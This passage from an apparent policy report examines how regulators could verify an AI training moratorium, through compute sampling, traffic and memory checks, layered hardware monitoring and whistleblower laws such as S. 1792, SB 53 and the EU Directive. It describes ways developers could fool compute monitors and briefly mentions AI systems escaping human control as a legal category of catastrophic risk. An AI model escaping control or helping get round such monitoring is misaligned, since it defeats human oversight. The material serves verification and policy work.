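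Imperfect checks are a bigger difficulty. If a check detects only half of the violations sampled, the verifier needs twice as many samples. If a check wrongly flags 1% of compliant jobs, then by the same formula, 300 samples at a fully compliant site have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and would produce three on average. The regulator would need a slower, more reliable second check before it could accuse anyone.

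The samples must also be random and unknown to the owner in advance. An owner who knows which hours the verifier will choose can avoid prohibited work during those hours, and the formula then gives false confidence.

### Telling training from inference by traffic, power and memory

Under a ban on all large training runs, it may be enough for a regulator to show that the chips only ran finished models, without reconstructing every job.

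One way to check what declared chips are used for is to measure the traffic between them. During training, chips exchange changes to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, one full set of changes is 200 gigabytes, which is far larger than a chatbot's questions and answers.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* considers a limit on this traffic especially promising. In its example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow link can carry text, but it cannot carry the changes to a large model's weights quickly enough for efficient training. At 10 megabits a second, for example, it could carry more than a million characters of text a second, but 200 gigabytes of weight changes would take almost two days. In ordinary training, the chips exchange these changes every few seconds or minutes.

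Inspectors could probably enforce this limit by slightly modifying existing equipment, without seeing any code, but they would need physical access to the site. A service that sends out video would need a faster link, so it would need a different check.

A single group of chips could still train a model under the limit. At 40% of peak speed, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months and 10^25 in about six years. A developer might also use DiLoCo methods to spread a training run over several groups. Smaller groups and slower links would make training harder, but also make it harder to run large models for customers.

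Power use is easier to record but harder to interpret. A training run produces a regular cycle in power use, but some other loads produce a similar one, and a developer could run useless calculations to smooth it out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* says that jobs will probably be difficult to classify from power use alone when a state is trying to cheat. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could record the power use of known jobs at that site and compare later readings with it.

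The chips' memory contains more direct evidence of training. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes when it answers questions at 16-bit precision. A common training method needs roughly eight times as much, because the chips also store proposed changes and running averages for every weight. High memory use alone is weak evidence of training, since a busy chatbot also fills memory with its users' conversations. But answering questions doesn't change the weights, so two memory snapshots that show the same model with different weights are strong evidence of training.

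Verifiers need to read that memory without letting the owner tamper with the result. A secure processor attached to the chip could compare the memory's contents with the declared job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* describes a version housed in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering.

Proof that a site ran only inference would not prove that development had stopped, because a permitted model can write training data or research code that a developer then moves to another site. The regulator therefore also has to check what happens to these outputs, for example by comparing them with the data used in approved training runs elsewhere.

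### Three layers of technical checks

Baker and colleagues combine many of these methods into layers, so that one can catch what another misses. Their working paper of July 2025 draws on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and it covers the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Of its six layers, three depend on staff and intelligence agencies. The other three are technical:

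| Layer | How it would work | Main strength | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | The chip logs traces of its own activity for confidential analysis | The most detailed view of how the chip is used | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips and look for differences from the declared jobs | Engineers could add them to existing chips | Nobody can yet prove from this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job; the strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
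| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, while trusted chips re-run samples and check the total | Engineers could add them to existing chips | Verifiers need separate trusted clusters, tamper-proof enclosures and better predictions of normal use |

Security features inside the chip could leave the smallest margin of error, and companies already use some of them against hackers. But they are hard to use between rival countries. China would have to trust a chip designed by an American company, and the United States would have to trust that Chinese engineers had not altered the chip after delivery. The external devices avoid part of this problem because both countries could examine them before installation.

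A full version of any one layer could, in principle, verify compliance by itself. Several layers together would be much stronger, provided they fail for different reasons. If each of the three technical layers has a 30% chance of missing a violation, and their failures are independent, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time. If the same trusted cluster analyses the data from two of the layers, a flaw in that cluster could defeat both, so the figure would be higher.

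Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every technical problem they identify, but they warn that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Researchers can use the plan as a list of problems to solve, but a government could not rely on it yet.

### What engineers had built by late 2026

Work on these tools grew during 2026. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers met at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) to discuss recomputation, analog sensors and ways to analyse data without exposing it. In August, Time magazine reported on a small group of engineers building technology to make a slowdown possible (Perrigo, 2026, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*).

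No complete system seems to have a published error rate from tests against a determined cheat. Dean and Larsen's 6% figure for allocation audits is an estimate. The error rate of the technical layers would be hard even to estimate, because it depends on how well the cheat understands the system.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* judged in November 2024 that the vast majority of its methods still needed years of research. It called the secure shared data centre needed for re-running jobs "a tall order", but suggested that physical access, such as inspections, could often replace missing technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) was more hopeful, concluding that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides had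 checked. The two forecasts differ less than they seem to, because both depend on political support.

Some researchers want to begin by verifying inference, because a verifier can run the same permitted model on the same question and compare the answers. This would suit a complete pause on training, but a rule that allows small training runs needs a check on the training itself. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, considers training harder to verify but warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into inference alone. The warning seems reasonable, since every moratorium proposal with a FLOP threshold permits some training below it.

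### Protecting trade secrets and model weights

An inspection could spread the technology that a moratorium is meant to contain. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model without paying for its training, and the training code may show how to build a better one. Monitoring devices could also give hackers a way into the data centre. Companies and governments therefore have good reasons to object to inspections, though a developer that is breaking the rules would raise the same objections.

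The simplest way to protect confidential information is to collect less of it. Seals, power meters and limits on network speed require no access to code or weights. A domestic regulator can also bind auditors to secrecy and penalize leaks, as financial regulators do. No court could enforce such a duty on both sides of an agreement between the United States and China, so more of the protection would have to come from technology.

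Cankaya, in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, sets out one design for rival states. Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, would install network taps in existing data centres but leave the recorded data with the owner. The check would then run as follows:

1. The owner gives the verifier a "commitment" to each piece of data, which is a short code calculated from it. The verifier cannot work out the data from the code, and the owner cannot change the data later without the code failing to match.
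2. The verifier later picks a random subset of the data.
3. The owner enters that subset into a secure computer, which checks it against the commitments and re-runs the work.
4. The computer releases only an answer in a format that both sides agreed beforehand, such as whether the job matched its description.

The weights and code never reach the verifier. The two sides also don't need to agree on a chip that both trust, because they can repeat the calculation on different machines and compare the results. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* discusses the same approach and aims for a system in which evasion is either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. The equipment should also leave the data centre as secure as it was before. Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and invites engineers and policy experts to find its mistakes.

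Confidential computing, a feature of some recent Nvidia chips, could help protect the data during such a check. It lets a chip run only code that both sides have approved and keeps the data hidden from everyone else, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* warns that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually offer stronger protection. They let an owner mathematically prove a claim about a computation, such as that a training run stayed below 10^24 FLOP, without revealing the code or weights. Producing these proofs for large AI models still takes far too much computation.

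The verifier's power also needs limits. Baker and colleagues would restrict monitoring to large-scale computing and thoroughly examine every tap and sensor. If a device can also disable chips, they suggest requiring several parties to approve its use, so that no single government could shut down another's data centres.

Customers' privacy can conflict with a complete audit. Some businesses pay for a service that keeps no copy of their text, and Dean and Larsen's logs would leave those conversations out. The auditor would see which account used the model and for how long, but not what the model was used for. A developer could therefore hide its own research by running it through such an account. A regulator could ask the developer to prove that each large account belongs to a real, independent customer. This would keep the conversations private but still reveal who the customers are.

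## What insiders can report and which laws protect them now

Checks on chips are weakest when a violation depends on what people intend or have agreed to hide. If a developer runs its own research through a private customer account, the chips leave the same traces as they would for a real customer, but the engineers who set up the account know that the research is the developer's own.

### Violations that chips do not reveal

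Insiders can report false labels, for example. An auditor who samples projects at random can easily miss a small one that the developer has mislabelled. If an engineer on the project identifies the job, the auditor has to examine only one entry instead of hundreds.

Insiders can also warn the regulator before a violation happens. A large data centre can cross a threshold within hours, so a meter there would reveal a forbidden run too late to prevent it. Preparing the run takes much longer, because engineers have to collect data, write and test code, and reserve the chips. Any of them could report the plan during that time.

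Some employees may receive orders to mislead inspectors. A manager might tell technicians to move chips before a count, run useless calculations to disguise a training run's power use, or keep a certain team away during a visit. The inspectors' measurements would then look normal. A technician who reports such an order also warns the regulator that its earlier measurements at that site may be worthless.

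Forbidden research may be the hardest violation to see from outside, because much of it needs few chips. The MIRI draft treaty, for example, bans some research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check such a ban. It cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers produced around half of those innovations with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 operations in total.

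Eight H100s could perform that many operations in less than four days. They would also fall below the draft's cap of 16 chips for unmonitored sites, so the owner would not have to declare them. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters worldwide. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work in a small test fail at scale. But a patient group could make progress on ideas that do not need a large test.

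### Whistleblowers among 28 ways to check research

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying a research ban. Eight help to find or prevent covert projects, twelve apply to declared organisations such as OpenAI, five check what declared chips do, and three limit the spread of dangerous models and knowledge. Scher ranks whistleblowers first for covert projects, ahead of intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, lie detectors and sting operations. The ranking reflects Scher's informal judgement of costs and benefits, since nobody has tested these mechanisms against a real ban.

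Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. Both are well established, and governments could set up secure and anonymous reporting channels without waiting for new technology. Whistleblowing is also less intrusive than most of the alternatives. A government that monitors researchers' computers could use the same software against political opponents, but a reporting channel that employees choose to use would give it little such power.

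There are few enough relevant specialists for a regulator to reach them. Scher estimates tens of thousands, though estimates range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is included. A regulator could teach these people what the ban forbids and where to report a violation. A secret project would have to recruit from the same group, and anyone who turned down an offer could report it. Scher also guesses that a ban with credible penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

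These advantages depend on people doing the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an international agreement takes effect. A covert project might then need only chips, a capable model and a few trusted staff, so far fewer people could expose it. For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated checks, such as AI systems that review research code and monitor what models are asked to do. These checks could run all the time, whereas a whistleblower has to notice something and decide to act.

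Other mechanisms in the catalogue could make an insider's task easier. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way or planned. Scher acknowledges that this would not stop a highly competent cheat. But a colleague who knew about a secret project would recognise the statement as false and could show it to the regulator.

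Developers could also register their research plans in advance. An employee may find it hard to judge whether an experiment with a new training method counts as forbidden research, and specialists may disagree. Checking whether the experiment is on the register is much easier.

### Why the law protects reports of crimes better than warnings

Employers in most of the United States can dismiss a worker for almost any reason that no law forbids. Whistleblower laws create exceptions, but the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, notes that traditional protections often cover only reports of conduct that is already illegal. This limit gives courts a fairly clear test, since they can compare the reported conduct with a statute, but it works badly in a new industry, where employees may see a serious danger years before a legislature writes a rule about it.

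*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a company's safety test finds that its new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with weak safeguards and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee confidentially reports the true results to a government agency and loses their job. Bullock and Arnold doubt that the law in mid-2025 would have given the employee any recourse, because it was unclear whether the company had broken any law.

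Wider protection that covered every disclosure about any imagined danger would let a resentful employee give trade secrets to a competitor and call it a warning. Legislatures have dealt with this by requiring the danger to be serious and by limiting who may receive the report. For example, the law already protects federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, and railway workers who report hazardous conditions.

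The issue came to public attention in May 2024, when news reports revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares in the company they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold explain that the agreements would have indefinitely barred former employees from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of facts that were already public.

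Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that year, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million of equity at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After the press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the provisions. The promise covered OpenAI's former staff, but the law still allowed other developers to offer similar contracts. Even a contract that a court would refuse to enforce can keep employees quiet, because few want to pay for the lawsuit needed to challenge it.

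In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about serious risks from AI. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking openly. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because they focus on illegal activity and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

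A moratorium would remove much of this difficulty by making the conduct illegal. An employee who reports a training run above 10^25 operations would need only a reasonable belief that the run had exceeded the limit, and would no longer have to persuade a court that it was dangerous. Existing laws against retaliation would often apply without amendment.

Part of the gap would remain, because a developer might find a dangerous technique in a run just below the threshold, or build a powerful system from many small steps that the rule does not add together. An employee who reported either would again be warning of a lawful danger. The same is true if companies only promise to pause, or if a government signs a treaty but its legislature never enacts its limits.

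### The laws and bills compared

As of December 2026, the United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a Senate bill numbered S. 1792, would be the first. California protects some AI employees through SB 53, its law on frontier AI. New York dropped similar provisions from its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act but has a strong general whistleblower law. In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

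| Law and status | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 (bill in committee) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law connected with AI; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, Congress; supervisors and colleagues with power to act | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs |
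| California's SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | The state Attorney General, federal authorities; supervisors and certain colleagues | Lawsuit, court orders against retaliation, legal fees |
| California's general law (in force) | All employees, but not contractors | Violations of any law | Any government or law enforcement agency; supervisors and colleagues with power to act | Lawsuit, court orders against retaliation; state fine of up to $10,000 |
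| New York's RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027) | Nobody | Members of the public may report critical safety incidents, but without protection | A new state office | None |
| New York's general law (in force) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Lawsuit for reinstatement and lost pay |
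| EU Whistleblower Directive (in force through national laws) | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders and job applicants; also relatives and people who help | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act, and attempts to hide them | Internal channels, national authorities and EU bodies; the public in some cases | Compensation and interim relief under national law |

**The federal bill.** Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a companion bill in the House. Bullock and Arnold thought then that it was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. But in mid-2026 PolicySoup's page tracking the bill still showed it in the Senate committee that first received it, and it appears to have gone no further. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January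 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would fill the gap that the open letter described, because it would protect some reports of danger as well as reports of crime. It would also prevent employers from using a contract to take these rights away or force a dispute into private arbitration. An employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal or other harm. The employer would then have to prove that it would have done the same without the report.

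This rule matters because companies rarely admit to retaliation. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company denied any connection and gave another reason, which she disputes. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, and a lawsuit over such a dismissal may depend largely on which side has to prove its account.

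Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several weaknesses. Under the bill, an employee who reports a danger must also show that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to it. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a company could point to a minor safety measure and argue that the employee is not protected. This gap would matter less under a federal moratorium, because an employee who reported a violation could rely on the bill's protection for reporting illegal acts.

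That part of the bill covers only violations of federal law. If California passed a limit on research compute, such as the one in SB 27, an employee who reported a breach of it would have to rely on state protections or prove a danger. Gitau and colleagues point out that the bill does not protect a worker who refuses an unlawful order. A technician ordered to deceive inspectors would be protected for reporting the order, but might not be for refusing to carry it out.

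**California.** Under SB 53, "covered employees" may report a catastrophic risk even when nobody has broken a law. The definitions on FindLaw describe them as those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which include the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model, if these cause certain kinds of harm. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, but only when they report a violation.

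The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the first group hard to define. It might include everyone who works on information security or only the few people who study catastrophic risks, and courts may have to decide. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed the group. Employees who are unsure whether they belong to it have to risk speaking before they find out.

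SB 53 also sets a high threshold for the danger itself. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to create certain weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. An employee who sees a secret training run would struggle to show any of this before the model was finished.

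SB 53 gives employees of the largest developers an anonymous way to report inside the company. According to the text on FindLaw, the company must update the person who reported every month and share the reports with its directors at least every quarter, but not with a director accused in them. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a company could probably work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if few people are allowed to use the channel.

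A report to the government may have little effect unless the conduct is illegal. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a developer has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A moratorium with its own regulator would change this. It would not by itself change the state's $10,000 fine for retaliation, which is 0.002% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which SB 53 treats a developer as large. An employee's lawsuit is likely to cost the company far more than the fine.

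Congress might also override parts of SB 53. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. If SB 53's protections fell and S. 1792 did not pass, AI employees in California would lose their right to report a danger that breaks no law. The state's general whistleblower law would probably survive, because it applies to every industry.

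An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. Lawmakers removed that section, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists the absence of whistleblower protection as one of the main differences between New York's law and California's.

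The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a new state office to create a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. The office may review these reports but does not have to. Individuals cannot sue under the act, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

Those other rights are considerable. New York's general whistleblower law, Labor Law 740, covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" as well as illegal acts, according to a notice from Ithaca College. It also protects workers who object to such conduct or refuse to take part in it. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* defines employees to include former employees and many independent contractors. A contractor who tests models in New York therefore has better protection than one who does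 the same work in California, even though only California's AI law has a whistleblower section.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects more categories of people than any of the American laws. It covers whistleblowers' relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, which the Institute for Law & AI considers relevant to the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. It also covers reports of reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to occur, so an employee need not wait for a forbidden plan to begin.

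The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of particular EU laws, and the AI Act, which is one of them, does not ban large training runs. The Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations to notify the European Commission and manage the model's risks. An employee could report a missing notification. To protect employees who report a training run that violates the moratorium, the EU would have to write the moratorium into the AI Act or another law that the Directive covers.

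### An engineer learns of a forbidden run

Suppose the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is in force, and an engineer at a laboratory in San Francisco learns that 4,000 H100s have been training one model for 80 days. The engineer does not know how close to peak speed the chips have run. At 40% of peak, they have performed about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which is above the limit, but at 30% the total is about 8.3 × 10^24, which is below it.

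The engineer could have legal protection despite this uncertainty. California's general law requires only reasonable cause to believe that someone has violated the law, and S. 1792 and New York's law set a similar standard. The engineer could show how many chips were running and for how long, and explain the assumption about their speed. A numerical limit helps because a court can follow the calculation more easily than a dispute about whether a model is dangerous.

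Under present law, the engineer would rely mainly on California's general protections. Exceeding the pause would violate a federal statute, so any employee could report it to a government agency. The engineer would not have to be a covered employee under SB 53 or show that the model might kill more than 50 people. Without the pause, the same run would be legal, and the engineer would have to meet both requirements.

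If the laboratory fired the engineer, a California court could order it to stop the retaliation while the case continued. SB 53 allows such an order when there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The Institute for Law & AI describes the same remedy for other employees who report violations. Lawsuits often take years, so an early order could matter a great deal to someone who has lost a salary.

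If Congress had passed S. 1792, the engineer could also complain to the Secretary of Labor, then take the case to federal court and ask for a jury if the Secretary had not decided it within 180 days. A laboratory with 10,000 H100s could finish several training runs of 10^25 operations before the first hearing. The remedy would compensate the engineer, but the regulator would need another way to stop the training.

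The compensation could be large but still less than the loss. An engineer earning $300,000 a year who won after two years without work would receive $1.2 million in double back pay, plus interest and legal costs. Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million in equity at stake. Gitau and colleagues note that S. 1792 does not explicitly mention equity and that the case law on unvested shares is unsettled, although a court could include lost shares in the damages.

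In New York, Labor Law 740 would help the engineer, but the RAISE Act would not. Before going to a public body, the engineer would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, which could give the laboratory time to delete its records. The law makes an exception when an employee reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence, and an engineer who had found a secret run might well believe that.

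The EU Directive would probably give little protection to an engineer employed in the United States, because it takes effect through EU members' national laws. A colleague in the laboratory's Dublin office could use it to report that the company had failed to notify the Commission, if the AI Act applied to the model. The colleague could also go to the press if the authorities failed to act or if the danger to the public was imminent. S. 1792 and the two states' laws do not expressly protect a report to a journalist.

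S. 1792 lists regulators and law enforcement agencies among the permitted recipients of a report but does not mention foreign or international bodies. If a treaty sent Chinese and American inspectors to the laboratory, the engineer could not be sure that the law allowed a private conversation with them. These employment laws also would not prevent a prosecution, so an engineer who had helped set up the run could still go to prison for it, even if the laboratory could not legally dismiss them for reporting it.

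### People who know but have less protection

The engineer in this example is fairly well protected as an employee in California. Neither SB 53 nor the state's general law would cover a contractor doing the same job there, unless the contractor worked full-time and long-term and a court accepted that they were really an employee. Frontier developers often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, so some of the people most likely to notice a violation have the least protection.

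Protection depends on location as well as job title, because California's whistleblower laws apply only to people whose employment contracts come under Californian law. A technician hired locally at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, who saw undeclared chips arriving could not use SB 53 to report them. S. 1792 would give that technician the same rights as an engineer in San Francisco. Its definition of a violation is not limited to violations by the worker's own employer, so it would also protect a cloud company's staff from retaliation by that company if they reported a customer's forbidden run.

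External auditors and evaluators have less certain protection. Gitau and colleagues describe researchers at independent organisations who test a developer's models before release. These researchers may have no employment relationship with the developer, so S. 1792 might not let them act against the developer if it retaliated, for example by ending their organisation's access to its models. The external auditors whom six large AI companies agreed to hire by the end of 2026 could face the same problem.

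The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 shows how much such definitions can matter. It protects employees who report fraud at publicly traded companies. Gitau and colleagues cite Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who helped write the law and complained that the Labor Department's narrow reading had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases. In many of them, the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the traded company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later confirmed that it also covers contractors' employees. AI developers often split their work among subsidiaries, cloud providers and testing firms, so a moratorium that protected only a developer's direct employees could have the same gap in coverage.

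## Designing protection and a reporting channel

A legislature that enacts a moratorium can protect whistleblowers in the same law, and it has several texts to copy, including the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792). In June 2026, two of the Act's sponsors proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

Two guides discuss what such a law should contain. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wrote *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* before California enacted SB 53. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives a longer list of recommendations. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, helped produce that guide.

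### Who the law should cover

The people who could notice a violation work for many different companies. Scher and colleagues hope that insiders would report training runs above the threshold or outside monitoring, forbidden research, and new chips that were diverted or made without the required security features. A developer's engineers may know about a training run, but someone at a chip factory, a distributor or a cloud company is more likely to notice a diverted shipment.

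A drafter can either list the protected jobs or protect anyone who learns of a violation through work. The EU Whistleblower Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2019) takes the second approach. It covers information about the person's own organisation and any other they deal with through work. It also covers former staff and job applicants, so a researcher who heard about a secret project in an interview could report it.

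LawAI thought the version of SB 53 then under debate was close to ideal because it covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers. Ganz and Koch would also cover board members, applicants, close relatives, and people whom an employer suspects of being whistleblowers. The last group matters when reports are anonymous, since a manager may dismiss the wrong person.

External evaluators need their own clause in a whistleblower law because the developer whose systems they test does not employ them. Gitau and colleagues propose covering any person to whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. "Person" in American law includes organisations, so an evaluation firm could itself sue a developer that cut off its access in retaliation.

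Ganz and Koch also want the law to protect "duty speech", meaning warnings that people give as part of their job. Without this protection, a company could argue that a compliance officer who told a manager that compute logs were false was only doing routine work and so was not protected as a whistleblower.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers may need extra reporting channels and legal frameworks if the law extends to contractors and third parties. The EU directive limits this burden by requiring companies with at least 50 workers to open an internal channel only to their own workers. Companies can decide whether to admit contractors and suppliers, who can report directly to the authorities.

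### How certain a whistleblower has to be

Both guides would base protection on what the whistleblower believed, even if the report turns out to be wrong. If the law protected only correct reports, an engineer would have to risk their career on the result of an inspection that had not yet happened. LawAI suggests protecting anyone who believes "in good faith" that they are reporting a serious danger, a standard that Illinois already uses. Ganz and Koch ask for a reasonable belief, meaning one that someone with similar expertise would have held in the same situation.

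The two standards differ for honest but careless reports. Suppose a network engineer sees heavy traffic between two halls and reports a secret training run without opening the job list, which would have shown a routine backup. The engineer acted in good faith, but a court might decide that a competent colleague would have looked at the list. Ganz and Koch's standard protects companies better against such mistakes. It does not require everyone to have expert knowledge, because a court would compare a security guard with other security guards.

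Ganz and Koch would protect a report whatever the whistleblower's motive, and even if somebody had already disclosed the same information. A resentful technician can still be right about the number of chips in a building, but employers often use motive and prior disclosure to defeat valid claims.

The law also has to say what counts as a violation. The EU directive includes acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without breaking its wording. With similar wording in a moratorium law, an employee could report a developer that split its training into rounds, each just below the compute threshold. Both guides would also protect reports of a serious danger when no one has broken the law, such as a dangerous model trained just below the threshold.

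### Who may receive the report

The guides disagree most clearly about which reports the law should protect. LawAI wants the law to create a formal reporting process, such as a hotline or a government office. It suggests that if companies fear for their trade secrets, the law could protect only people who use that process. Ganz and Koch would protect reports to supervisors, regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General and members of Congress.

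A single reporting channel keeps sensitive material with people trained to handle it, and employees don't have to work out which agency is responsible. But an employee who first asked a manager whether a run was legal would have no protection, even though that conversation might quickly clear up a misunderstanding. Whistleblowers would also have nowhere else to go if the office running the channel ignored them.

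A drafter could combine the two proposals by letting the type of information determine who may receive it. Employees could tell any of Ganz and Koch's recipients about a forbidden run, including where it was taking place and when it started. Only the secure office could receive code, technical designs or test results that might help someone copy a dangerous model.

Reports to the press are harder to settle. Ganz and Koch acknowledge that international best practice protects them when the danger is urgent or the authorities have failed to act, but they advise against it in the United States because it has no precedent there. Gitau and colleagues, who include both Ganz and Koch, recommended the opposite for S. 1792 in the same month. They would protect a public disclosure in any of three situations:

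- the whistleblower has already used the official channels and nobody took adequate action within a reasonable time
- the whistleblower reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to the public
- the whistleblower reasonably believes that an official report would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence

This protection would not cover classified information. The EU directive has similar conditions and gives the authorities three months to respond, or six in justified cases. In three months, 10,000 H100s could perform three times as many operations as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would allow. The second and third conditions would therefore matter more than the first. However, an article about a secret training run might describe the method that made it work, and LawAI warns that public disclosures could help criminals or foreign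 powers reproduce dangerous capabilities. A law could protect an employee who tells a journalist that a run exists but not one who hands over technical details.

### Secrecy contracts and confidential files

Many employees in the technology industry sign broad non-disclosure agreements. A law can deal with these contracts in three ways, which differ in strength.

The draft of SB 53 that LawAI examined barred any "rule, regulation, or policy" against whistleblowing, but LawAI thought this wording would probably not cover an agreement with a single employee. A stronger law, like the one proposed in S. 1792, would make such agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers. LawAI recommends this approach and considers it less controversial than a third option, which is to forbid companies to use such agreements at all.

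Ganz and Koch prefer a prohibition on contracts that deter reporting. So do Gitau and colleagues, because even an unenforceable contract can keep people silent. Their model is Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. The rule makes it illegal to impede anyone from contacting the SEC, and the SEC does not have to show that a particular employee kept quiet as a result. Under a similar rule, a moratorium regulator could read a developer's standard contracts and act before anyone had a violation to report. Ganz and Koch would also require companies to tell staff about their rights through workplace notices or a yearly letter that each employee must acknowledge.

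A whistleblower may also need to show the regulator confidential documents. According to LawAI, the American Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Because a moratorium would make forbidden training runs illegal, this immunity would cover disclosures made to report them. But the only officials it covers are federal, state and local ones, so a law implementing a treaty would have to add the treaty's inspectors.

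The EU directive protects people from liability for a disclosure if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to reveal the breach. They are also not liable for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. An engineer could therefore hand over a job log that was open to the whole team, but breaking into a colleague's account to get it could still lead to prosecution.

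Necessity is a vague standard for someone deciding what to copy, so a moratorium law could give examples. Job logs, chip inventories, messages ordering a false label, and photographs of a server hall would usually be enough to start an inquiry. Copying model weights would not be necessary, because inspectors can examine them on site, and a stolen copy would create the danger the moratorium is meant to prevent. The law could exclude weights from protection altogether.

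### Proving retaliation

Ganz and Koch recommend a two-step burden of proof, which S. 1792 largely follows. The employee first shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer must then prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The employer's evidence has to be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than the employee's, because the company holds most of the records.

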